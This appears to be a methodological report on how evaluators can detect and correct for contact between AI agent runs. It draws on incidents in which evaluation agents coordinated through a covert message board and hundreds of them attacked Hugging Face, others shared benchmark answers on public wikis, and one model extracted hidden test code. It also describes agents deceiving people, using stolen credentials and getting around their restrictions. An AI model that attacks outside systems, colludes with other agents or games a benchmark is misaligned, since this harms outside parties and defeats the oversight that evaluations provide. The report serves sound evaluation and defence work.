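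OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. The effects of difficulty and running time are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task tends to keep working until its budget runs out. To separate them, an evaluator would need to compare solvable and impossible tasks on which agents actually used the same amount of reasoning. OpenAI's published results treat the two factors separately, so they do not show how much each contributed.

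### How much contact amplified the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that pooling their work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". The most dramatic figure supporting amplification comes from Wijk and colleagues. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. But the rate depends heavily on which agents are counted in the total.

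| Agents in the denominator | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
| All users of the main board, 8–13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| All agents launched, if there were 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.4% |

The rates in the last two rows are illustrative, because OpenAI has disclosed only that it launched tens of thousands of agents. They are also minimums, because the 700 attackers all come from data on agents that used the board, which would miss any agent that attacked an outside system without using it.

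None of these rates is an amplification ratio, which also requires the rate for similar agents without a board. The agents that never found the board are not a fair control group, because those that found it had often received an impossible task and were already looking for ways to cheat when they came across the messages. Some also had very large budgets. The same tendencies could have led these agents to both the board and the attack.

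The counts alone don't show how much contact between agents changed the attack rate. If all 700 agents would have attacked Hugging Face without contact, the ratio of the rate with contact to the rate without it would be 1. If only the agent that first found a way in would have done so, the ratio would be 700. If that agent also needed the board to get started, the rate without contact would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

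The timing is evidence against the first extreme. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. After another agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds left other work and joined within hours. So many simultaneous changes of plan are hard to explain without communication. The attack looks like a discovery that spread, so the 700 attackers amount to one observation, not 700.

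Some of what the agents did also logically required other agents. In one kind of experiment, an agent risked its own task to produce information that would arrive only after its run had ended, so it could help only other agents. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They base this on reading the records, not on an experiment with lone agents.

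Wijk and colleagues are much less sure that coordination helped the agents achieve their goal. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way around the scoring check they feared, and they sometimes overwrote one another's work. The researchers could not determine how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. Contact between agents could therefore have increased the harm to outsiders without increasing the number of tasks solved.

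Posts on the board also occasionally led agents to hold back. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. It dropped the plan after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A few agents refused to take part in the attack at all. But OpenAI describes an agent that paused over running unauthorised code, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. The number of attackers doesn't show which of these effects was stronger.

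A proper controlled experiment would use the same model, tasks and budgets in sealed environments, with a simulated outside platform to attack. Some agents would have a shared board and others would not, and the evaluator would repeat the experiment with several separate groups. Outside researchers cannot run it with the original model because OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to its weights.

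After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The company found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT product. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and "can" leaves open how typical the reduction is. Still, it means that the July rates should not be applied directly to products that customers use.

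### Contact through public websites and at another evaluator

Agents from separate runs can also come into contact on sites the evaluator does not control. The website collusion.wiki, by outside analysts, documents about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public wikis in May and June 2026, mostly on an obscure German one. The agents used more than 3,700 names, though a name may not correspond to exactly one agent. The analysts believe the case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

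The agents appear to have had a timed research task with about five rounds of questions. They had plenty of time for the first question, but as little as 65 seconds for later ones. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so an agent could benefit greatly from learning the next question in advance. They could supposedly read the web but not write to it. On 16 June they began coordinating on a large scale and made around 13,000 edits over the following week. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions.

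The analysts can see only what the agents posted, not their reasoning or instructions, and they label their account as a best guess. Their claims have different levels of support:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Agents shared answers on the wikis | The posts themselves, most of which are still public | Established |
| The agents ran on OpenAI models | Their chosen names, and page requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-reading tool | Strong inference |
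| OpenAI ran the agents internally | 98.5% of about 17,000 edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses, and few outsiders could afford the scale | Plausible, but Microsoft has other customers |
| OpenAI staff ended the activity | Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI began on 21 June, and regular editing stopped a day later | Inference from timing |
| The task was an evaluation | It resembles a training task as much as a test | Unknown |
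| Contact raised the agents' scores | Many agents received identical questions | Likely, but nobody outside has the scores |

The wiki case provides weaker evidence of who was responsible than the ExploitGym incident does, but it shows more directly how interference could distort a benchmark. When several runs receive the same question, the rest can copy the first correct answer. The problem also spread beyond the test, and the wiki's administrator had to delete pages by hand.

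The UK's AISI reported a related problem in August 2026, in which instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across runs during its cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards. The AISI case involved a different developer and a different evaluator, so the cause is unlikely to lie only in OpenAI's training or its shared service. These cases were noticed because something went wrong, so they do not show how often contact occurs in ordinary evaluations.

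### An inventory of everything the runs share

The evaluator's first check, before any agent starts, is to list every resource that more than one run can reach, including software services, caches, storage, accounts, websites and the scorer. The list should record whether a run can change each resource, whether another run can see the change, how long the change lasts and who resets it. A resource can connect two runs even if they never overlap.

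Evaluators should test whether each resource keeps runs separate, rather than rely on its stated purpose or permissions. For example, OpenAI provided its shared service for installing software, and the agents on the wiki supposedly had read-only permission. One way to test a resource is to place a unique, harmless marker in one run and search for it in the others. If the marker appears in another run, the two runs are connected.

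A marker that stays in its own run is weaker evidence of separation. Markers can reveal material that leaks by itself, but a capable agent may look for a route that an ordinary test never uses. OpenAI now plans to use its own models to continuously test the boundaries between its research environments. A smaller evaluator could tell two agents in a closed test environment to contact each other and see whether they succeed.

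The evaluator also has to test every route through which runs could communicate, because agents may switch to another if one is closed. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through its software service in the period studied. The rest went through other parts of the service, and some agents also exchanged files on outside platforms. The agent that founded the main board did not know that another board had started about five hours earlier.

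### Traces left by earlier runs

An environment that is clean at the start of an evaluation can become contaminated as runs finish. Before each new batch, the evaluator can compare every shared resource with a saved copy of its original state. This comparison should use records that the agents cannot change. Unexpected files, accounts or messages are reasons to stop and reset the environment.

For tasks with internet access, the evaluator should also search the web for the exact wording of the questions and for distinctive parts of the answers. Most of the wiki posts remain public, so a later agent could find them through an ordinary search, even if it came from another company and had no contact with the original agents. Resetting the evaluator's own machines would not remove those posts.

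A model can also retain effects of contact between agents during its training. An outside evaluator cannot remove these effects, but can ask the developer whether training runs shared any resources and whether anyone observed unauthorised communication. The answers affect how thoroughly the evaluator needs to test the boundaries between runs.

### Comparing early runs with late ones

If runs are independent, their order should not affect the results. An increase in the behaviour or the score from early to late runs is a sign of interference. In an invented example, ten agents receive the same question one after another, and each has a 40% chance of solving it alone. As soon as one succeeds, it posts the answer, and all later agents copy it. The chance of a correct answer then rises from 40% for the first agent to about 99% for the tenth.

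The first agent still has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer, and only its run gives an uncontaminated estimate. The chance rises to 64% for the second agent, 92% for the fifth and over 99% for the tenth. Across all ten runs, the average is about 85%, more than double the rate for an agent working alone.

For a fair comparison, the evaluator should assign tasks and configurations to starting times at random. Otherwise, a batch of easier tasks at the end would produce the same rise. The evaluator should sort runs by start time rather than finish time, because hard tasks take longer and tend to finish late. The evaluator can then shuffle the order of runs within each task many times and check how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one.

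A flat trend does not prove that the runs were separate. Runs that start together may exchange information from the beginning, and a rare behaviour may produce too few cases to show a trend. Early and late runs on a live website can differ because the site changed. The evaluator still needs to search the transcripts for material from other runs.

### Removing tasks that cannot be solved

Each task needs proof that an agent can complete it. This is usually a reference solution that follows the intended route and passes the scorer. The solution has to run in the final test environment, because a missing file, a blocked website or, as in AISI's earlier case, a configuration error can make even a well-designed task impossible.

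Past failures are a less reliable guide than a reference solution to whether a task can be solved. Removing the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved would probably also remove some hard but valid ones, and the benchmark could then no longer distinguish the strongest models. Some impossible tasks might remain because a model had once obtained the flag by an unintended route.

Customers also give agents impossible tasks, so an evaluator may want to know how agents respond to them. Those tasks belong in a separate test with stricter isolation and its own results. The agent should have an accepted way to report that a task is broken, and the scorer should give credit for using it correctly. OpenAI says it is expanding training in which graders reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

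Removing impossible tasks lowers the pressure on agents to look for each other but does not disconnect them. About 7% of the tasks discussed on the ExploitGym board had been solved by some model, and agents could perhaps have started a board from those alone.

### Analysing results by batch

A batch is a set of runs that could have reached one another, whether or not they did. The evaluator can divide runs among several environments that share no services, instead of placing them all in one. The next table gives the effective sample size of 1,200 runs for different batch sizes.

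| Runs per batch | Number of batches | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,101 | 632 | 218 |
| 100 | 12 | 603 | 110 | 24 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 92 | 10 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.1, splitting one batch of 1,200 runs into 12 batches of 100 raises the effective sample size from 10 to 110. It also limits how far a discovery can spread. Smaller groups may have a different correlation from larger ones, so the table is only a guide for planning.

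The evaluator then calculates the rate in each batch and bases the margin of error on how much the rates vary between batches. This margin is fair even if runs within a batch had contact that nobody noticed. The method needs a reasonable number of batches, because two or three give only a crude estimate of the variation. The ExploitGym data come from a single batch, so they cannot be used to estimate the variation or ρ.

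Evaluators comparing a team with single agents should randomly assign each configuration several batches of its own. Single agents that shared an environment with the team could pick up its discoveries, which would shrink the difference between the two configurations. If each configuration had only one environment, a leak in the team's environment would look like amplification.

The evaluator should also decide in advance what to do if agents make contact with each other, including who can stop a run. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw evidence of a message board and let the evaluation continue. Apart from the danger, continuing a connected batch adds little information. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the connected runs from 600 to 1,200 raises the effective sample size only from 9.85 to 9.93. Stopping the batch, resetting the environment and restarting with smaller groups would give a better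 estimate for the same money.

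## Finding the behaviour in transcripts and tracing where it began

After the runs finish, the evaluator has to find every case of the behaviour in the transcripts and work out where each one began. A long run produces more text than a person can reasonably read, so evaluators commonly have a language model search the transcripts first and then check its findings by hand.

### The usual review procedure

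Anthropic followed this approach when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with web access on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Each run could use up to 3 million tokens. The review had four steps:

1. Anthropic blocked known sources of the answers, in both the search tool and the tool that fetches pages.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flagged those in which the agent might have taken the answer from a web page about the benchmark and its questions.
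3. Staff checked all the flagged transcripts by hand.
4. They regraded the confirmed cases as incorrect.

On 17 February 2026, Anthropic lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved review found 3 cases that the original had missed. The March revision of the BrowseComp scores had the same cause.

The manual check could remove false alarms, but it could not have caught these cases because staff looked only at transcripts that the model had flagged. The 3 extra cases are not enough to calculate what share the original review missed, because Anthropic does not say how many cases that review found. If it found 27, it missed at least 10%, and if it found 3, it missed at least half. The improved review may have missed cases too.

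The manual check is still essential when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,266 runs contain it, and the reviewing model flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the clean ones. It will flag 9 real cases and about 63 false ones, so only one flag in eight is correct. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied monitors for agents that fail without any visible error. They concluded that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it, because most of its alarms are false when failures are rare. They also asked Mistral-24B, a fairly small open model, whether each run had failed. It answered yes for 99% of runs, when about 90% had failed, and its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance. An evaluator should therefore test a reviewing model on transcripts with known contents before relying on it.

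### How unequal detection distorts a comparison

A review that misses more cases in one configuration than in the other distorts the amplification ratio. In this invented example, both configurations had the same number of runs:

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 20 |
| Share that the review finds | 90% | 60% |
| Cases found | 9 | 12 |

The true ratio is 2, but the measured ratio is 12/9, or 1.33. In general,

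measured ratio = true ratio × (detection rate in the team / detection rate in the single agent)

If the review found only 45% of the team's cases, the measured ratio would be 1, hiding the amplification. If it found 60% in both configurations, the ratio would be correct, although both counts would be too low. False alarms that the manual check misses usually push the ratio towards 1. With 5 in each configuration, the example would give 17/14, or 1.21.

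Anthropic has not published detection rates for BrowseComp, so nobody outside the company can correct its ratio in this way.

### Estimating how many cases the review misses

An evaluator can measure the detection rate by planting cases. They run some agents on a private copy of the web that contains an answer key, and check the web server's log to confirm which agents opened it. They then mix those agents' transcripts with the real ones, without telling the reviewers which are which, and leave the planted cases out of the final count. If the review finds 45 of 50 planted cases in single-agent transcripts and 30 of 50 in team transcripts, the estimated detection rates are 90% and 60%. If it also finds 9 real cases in single-agent transcripts and 12 in team transcripts, dividing by these rates gives estimates of 10 and 20 cases, a ratio of 2.

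The correction is also uncertain. With 50 planted cases in each configuration, the 95% intervals for the detection rates are 79% to 96% and 46% to 72%. Even if the counts of 9 and 12 were exact, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.6. Including chance variation in those counts widens the range to roughly 0.8 to 4.9, so the evaluator would now learn more from extra real runs than from extra planted cases.

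Double review can estimate how many cases were missed without planting any. Suppose two reviewers read the team's transcripts independently, and the first finds 12 cases, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10 cases, which suggests that the first reviewer detects 60% of cases and that the total is 12/0.6, or 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times.

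The estimate assumes that a case one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both tend to find the obvious cases and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to miss the same cases, so a person and a model, or models from two developers, make a better pair.

The evaluator could also have people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. This avoids the models' shared blind spots but is inefficient for rare behaviour. If 8 missed cases remain among 1,266 runs, a sample of 100 will contain none of them about half the time.

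### Why team transcripts are harder to read

A single agent's transcript contains the search, the page and the answer in sequence, but an orchestrator's transcript may contain only the answer a subagent reported. In that case, a model reviewing only the orchestrator's transcript has nothing to flag. A model reviewing all the transcripts has much more to read and must connect events that may be far apart.

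Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how missing records affect a related task, finding the agent and step responsible for a team's failure. With complete records, a reviewing agent named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without each agent's inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues also examined an older collection of transcripts that contained only the agents' outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of those cases a developer could not reliably work out which agent was responsible.

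For every agent, the harness should record which agent started it, its brief, all incoming messages, the full text of each tool result and the time of each action. Most of this is easy to save during a run but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Tracing one case back to its start

In an invented case, a question asks for the name of the ship on which a certain botanist travelled. The team's answer, *Halcyon*, is correct, and the orchestrator's transcript looks clean. A reviewer works backwards from it:

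1. The orchestrator's final answer cites a museum page that subagent C found.
2. Subagent C's transcript shows that it found the page by searching for the botanist together with the name *Halcyon*. It already had the name from its brief.
3. The orchestrator wrote that brief after receiving a report from subagent A, which called *Halcyon* a strong candidate and gave no source.
4. Subagent A's transcript shows a search for the exact wording of the question. Its next tool call opened a page that lists the benchmark's questions and answers. None of the transcripts contains the name before this point.
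5. Subagent A's own brief told it to try several search terms, including the wording of the question, but did not mention answer keys.

The behaviour began when subagent A opened the page and used the answer. The orchestrator's brief made that more likely, but searching for a question's wording is ordinary research. The museum page is genuine, so a reviewer who stopped at subagent C's transcript would conclude that the team had solved the question properly.

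Searching all the transcripts for the answer and sorting the matches by time would lead to subagent A. The search has to include tool results as well as messages. It will fail if an agent paraphrased the answer or received it in encoded form, and it will return many irrelevant matches if the answer is a common word or a small number.

Which agent counts as responsible depends on the definition of responsibility. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A run with a leaked answer usually counts as a success, so an evaluator of unexpected behaviour has to look instead for the earliest improper step whose correction would have prevented the behaviour. Here that step is subagent A's use of the answer key.

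Chen and colleagues instead hold a later agent responsible if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed its chance. If the orchestrator's instructions required it to check sources, they would place the failure at the step where it accepted subagent A's report. A review can usefully record both steps, because the evaluator needs to block the leaked page and the developer needs to repair the check.

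### How well people and models attribute failures

Zhang and colleagues created the standard test of this skill, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Such labels are partly a matter of judgement. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the Who&When labels, were unsure about 15% to 30% of them, and settled the doubtful ones by discussion. Chen and colleagues later labelled 220 failures and measured the agreement between annotators before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

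Models were at first poor at tracing failures to their source. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best method for identifying the agent responsible was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at identifying the step, and it was right in 14.2%. Accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps, which is still short for a modern agent. The methods were more useful in aggregate. All three correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures in the transcripts from one hand-built system, despite many errors in individual cases.

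Later results are much better. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps, mark suspicious events and follow their effects through the run. This automates much of the backward tracing in the *Halcyon* case. They tested their method and several older ones with three newer models.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
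| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each measure, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records, their own 220 failures | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 reading the whole transcript at once, Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 with DeFA, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 with DeFA, injected errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

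With the same model, following the flow of information identified the correct step nearly three times as often as reading everything at once. A reviewer who relied on DeFA would still look at the wrong step in almost half of the Who&When cases.

The last row comes from 300 runs in Who&When Pro, a newer dataset. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the full dataset contains 12,326 runs in which researchers deliberately introduced an error. DeFA was far more accurate on the 300 runs than on the natural errors in Who&When. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that planted cases may be easier to find than real ones. If so, a detection rate based on planted cases is too high, and dividing a count by it will correct the count too little.

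Naming the right agent is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's runs but the right step in only 6.9%. A team has only a few agents, and some do most of the work, so a model can often blame the right one for the wrong reason.

Simple rules can also produce high scores. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif collected, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of the failed runs the agent gave up, and the labels marked that step as the decisive one. An evaluator who tests an attribution tool should compare it with rules such as "always the first step" and "always the last step".

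Other researchers classify failures instead of locating where they began. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025, lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which cover system design, coordination between agents and the checking of results. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 transcripts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is high, but 15 transcripts are a small sample for 14 categories, and annotators who agree on what went wrong may still disagree on where it began. MAST can help reviewers describe cases consistently, but it defines failure as not achieving the task's goal, so a team that passes by copying a leaked answer would not count as a failure.

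The behaviour in a run may also have more than one cause. *CatchBench* describes TRAIL, a collection of 148 transcripts in which people marked 841 errors, almost 6 per transcript. The newer taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes can interact. A review form with room for only one cause will hide the others.

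### METR's review of the ExploitGym transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had to do this work on a far larger scale when they investigated the ExploitGym incident, in which agents on separate runs coordinated through a message board. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. In six days at OpenAI's offices, they used roughly $400,000 in free API credits (prepaid use of a model) from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

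The investigators first had to get the right transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages to their authors, they found that most of the authors were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, and the results suggested that the set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for the message board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. In a new test with 100 random messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for 6 more. Any evaluator with an independent record of events, such as a server log, can check for missing transcripts in the same way.

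GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators had it search every transcript twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents without benefiting itself. It explained each relevant entry and rated how important the entry was from 1 to 5. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports totalling well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand but did not have time to read much of the output from some searches.

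The investigators know that the searches missed some cases. A search for deception missed one form of it, which a more specific search later found in at least 96 transcripts. The second search still missed several cases that the investigators already knew about. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Some of the records were also unreliable.

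Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer created a further risk. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and had given it a harmless-looking description, but the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. Some of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in the reviewer's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected it. They could have reduced this risk by repeating part of the review with another developer's model, though OpenAI would then have had to share confidential transcripts more widely.

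Tracing an event to its origin requires knowing what happened first, and the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time, for example in a web server's response. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Errors are probably larger where agents rarely saw the time, but the test could not measure this well. Errors of a few minutes matter when hundreds of agents change their plans within hours, so it is safer to have the harness record the time of every action.

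In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had assignments that led back to a single coordinator, which implies a 95% interval of about 17% to 48% for all the agents. The coordinator therefore reached a substantial share of them, but the sample does not show that they would have behaved differently without it.

### Replaying a run without the suspected cause

To test whether a message caused the behaviour, the evaluator can restore the run to the moment before the message arrived, remove or replace the message, and let the agents continue. One replay is weak evidence, so the evaluator has to replay the run many times both with and without the original message. If the behaviour appears in 16 of 20 replays with the message and 3 of 20 without it, the message made a large difference. If it appears in 16 of 20 with the message and 15 of 20 without it, the agents would probably have behaved the same way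 anyway.

Removing a whole agent is a cruder test, because the team also loses that agent's budget and its other findings. In the *Halcyon* case, the evaluator could keep subagent A but replace its report with one of similar length that names no ship. If the team then rarely reaches the answer, the report was probably decisive for this run. This test would not measure how often teams in general behave this way.

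Replay can mislead when either of two causes is enough to produce the behaviour. If subagents A and B both opened the answer key and reported it, removing one report changes nothing, so each looks harmless unless the evaluator removes both. In a chain of messages, removing any one of them may stop the behaviour. Replay can then show that subagent A's report and the orchestrator's brief were both necessary, but the evaluator still has to check which came first.

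Many failures have no single step to remove. Naagarajan and Streif used a strict form of replay on a customer-service benchmark to look for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped while success was still possible. Replay should work better when an agent opens an answer key, because that is a definite act.

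Replay has helped only modestly so far. When Chen and colleagues let a reviewing agent rerun the system to check its hypotheses, the reviewer's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% at naming the step and by less than one percentage point at naming the agent.

Replay also requires the same model, harness and environment. A web page may have changed since the run, and a shared message board would have to contain the same messages at the same moments. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct how hundreds of agents came to join the attack on Hugging Face, but they had no access to the deactivated internal model, so they could not remove the message that appeared to set off the attack and run the agents again. An evaluator who may need this test should save the model version, the state of the environment and a copy of every page the agents open during the run.

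## Correcting scores and reporting the result

Once reviewers have confirmed the affected runs, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring them. The rule applies only to the score, so each confirmed case still counts towards the rate of the behaviour, even if the behaviour does not recur when the run is repeated.

### Three ways to treat an affected run

The evaluator can count an affected run as a failure, discard it, or repeat it with the leak removed.

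If a run in which the agent copied a leaked answer is counted as a failure, the score estimates how often the system solves tasks by the intended route when a leak is available. This correction needs no new runs, but the score understates the system's ability if the agent could have solved the task without copying.

If an evaluator discards affected runs, the score measures the success rate only among the runs that remain. This is misleading if agents look for leaks mainly when they are stuck, because the evaluator then removes the hardest tasks and the score rises. The team and the single agent can also end up being scored on different tasks. Discarding is safer when the reason for it is a property of the task and doesn't depend on anything an agent did. ProgramBench, for example, is a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form. When Anthropic tested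 Claude Opus 5 on it, it left out 34 tasks because the original programs scored below 90% on the hidden tests.

Repeating the run estimates what the system would do without the leak, which is usually what readers of a benchmark want to know. The evaluator has to review the new run too, because the agent may find another copy of the answer. A less obvious problem is that only some runs get a second attempt.

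In an invented example, an agent can solve 60% of questions on its own, and every question has a leaked answer. The correct score is therefore 60%, but each rule gives a different result depending on when the agent uses the leak:

| When the agent uses the leak | Count as failure | Discard | Repeat once without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after its own search has failed | 60% | 100% | 84% |
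| By accident in 40% of runs, before it has made progress | 36% | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, the agent gets a second try only on runs that failed. It solves 60% of these, which adds 24 points to its single-attempt score. In the second row, counting the runs as failures penalises the agent for questions it could often have solved.

The transcripts record how long the agent worked before it opened the leaked source, so they can show which row is more accurate. It is more reliable to block that source and rerun every question it covers in both configurations, including the questions that agents answered without it.

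### The BrowseComp correction

Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores differently for the single-agent and multi-agent configurations. It marked the single agent's 3 flagged answers as wrong. For the multi-agent team, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 affected questions, and 8 answers were still correct. The last two rows of the next table are derived from the published figures, assuming that all 14 flagged answers had originally counted as correct.

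| Treatment of the flagged answers | Single agent | Team | Team's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 83.97% | 86.81% | 2.84 |
| Anthropic's correction | 83.73% | 86.57% | 2.84 |
| All marked wrong (derived) | 83.73% | 85.94% | 2.21 |
| All discarded (derived) | 83.93% | 86.69% | 2.77 |

Anthropic's correction removed 3 correct answers from each configuration's score, so the team's lead stayed at 36 questions. Marking the team wrong on all 11 of its repeated questions would have reduced the lead to 28. If Anthropic had instead repeated the single agent's 3 questions as well as the team's 11, the lead would have been between 33 and 36, depending on how many of the 3 the agent solved.

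The choice of rule also affects whether the lead is statistically significant. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 5.6 points for a lead of 2.84, and about −0.6 to 5.0 for a lead of 2.21. Only the first interval excludes zero. A question-by-question comparison would probably give narrower intervals, but Anthropic has not published the results needed for one.

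On the same day, Anthropic corrected the scores of a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the same way. It marked the 9 flagged single-agent answers wrong, which lowered the single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It repeated the 11 flagged team questions, and 5 answers were still correct, so the team's score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The team's lead grew from 7.90 to 8.06 points, even though it had more flagged answers. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the team would have scored 81.75% and its lead would have shrunk to 7.74 points (both derived).

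If 5 of the 11 answers stayed correct in the Sonnet correction, the team should have lost 6 questions and scored 82.15%. The published score implies that it lost 7, and Anthropic does not explain the difference.

The two models' teams together solved 13 of the 22 repeated questions (59%), although both scored above 80% overall. This suggests that the affected questions were harder than average, which is a reason not to discard them. However, 22 questions is a small sample.

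Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration of each model. For Sonnet 4.6, it reports scores of 64.69%, 69.67% and 74.01% with limits of 1, 3 and 10 million tokens. Only the last score had the improved check. The other two may still include unintended solutions, so the benefit of a larger token budget could be greater than the differences between these scores.

### A case where the rule changes the result

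The correction rule had a small effect on BrowseComp because at most about 1% of answers were affected. It had a much larger effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
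|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with this harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

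Discarding the affected runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success gave a value far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

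These results are for a single agent, so they are evidence about correction rules and not about teams. They do show that if a team cheated often and a single agent rarely did, the choice of rule could greatly change the team's score and barely change the single agent's when the two are compared.

### How system cards report teams

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The agents work as peers. Each sees the whole question, can search the web and run code, and can message the others. One of them coordinates the work and submits the answer. Anthropic also tested a lead agent that can start any number of subagents, which see only the lead's instructions.

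The card gives a limit of 1 million tokens per agent, so ten agents could use 10 million, the same as the largest single-agent limit. Charts show that configurations with more agents cost more, based on the tokens that all their agents used. The higher score therefore came with more spending, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra spending from the effect of communication.

A mistake in a stated limit can change how a reader interprets such a comparison. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic originally wrote that the multi-agent harnesses had a limit of 1 million tokens. Six days later, it corrected this to an unlimited budget.

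For Opus 5, Anthropic scanned the BrowseComp runs for leaked answers and counted every flagged problem as incorrect. This treats both configurations alike, but the card does not state how many problems were flagged in either. The scores give only an upper limit on that number. If each configuration answered all 1,266 questions once, about 81 of the team's answers and about 120 of the single agent's were marked incorrect. These totals include the flagged problems but do not separate them from ordinary wrong answers, so the scores cannot show whether the team found more leaks than the single agent.

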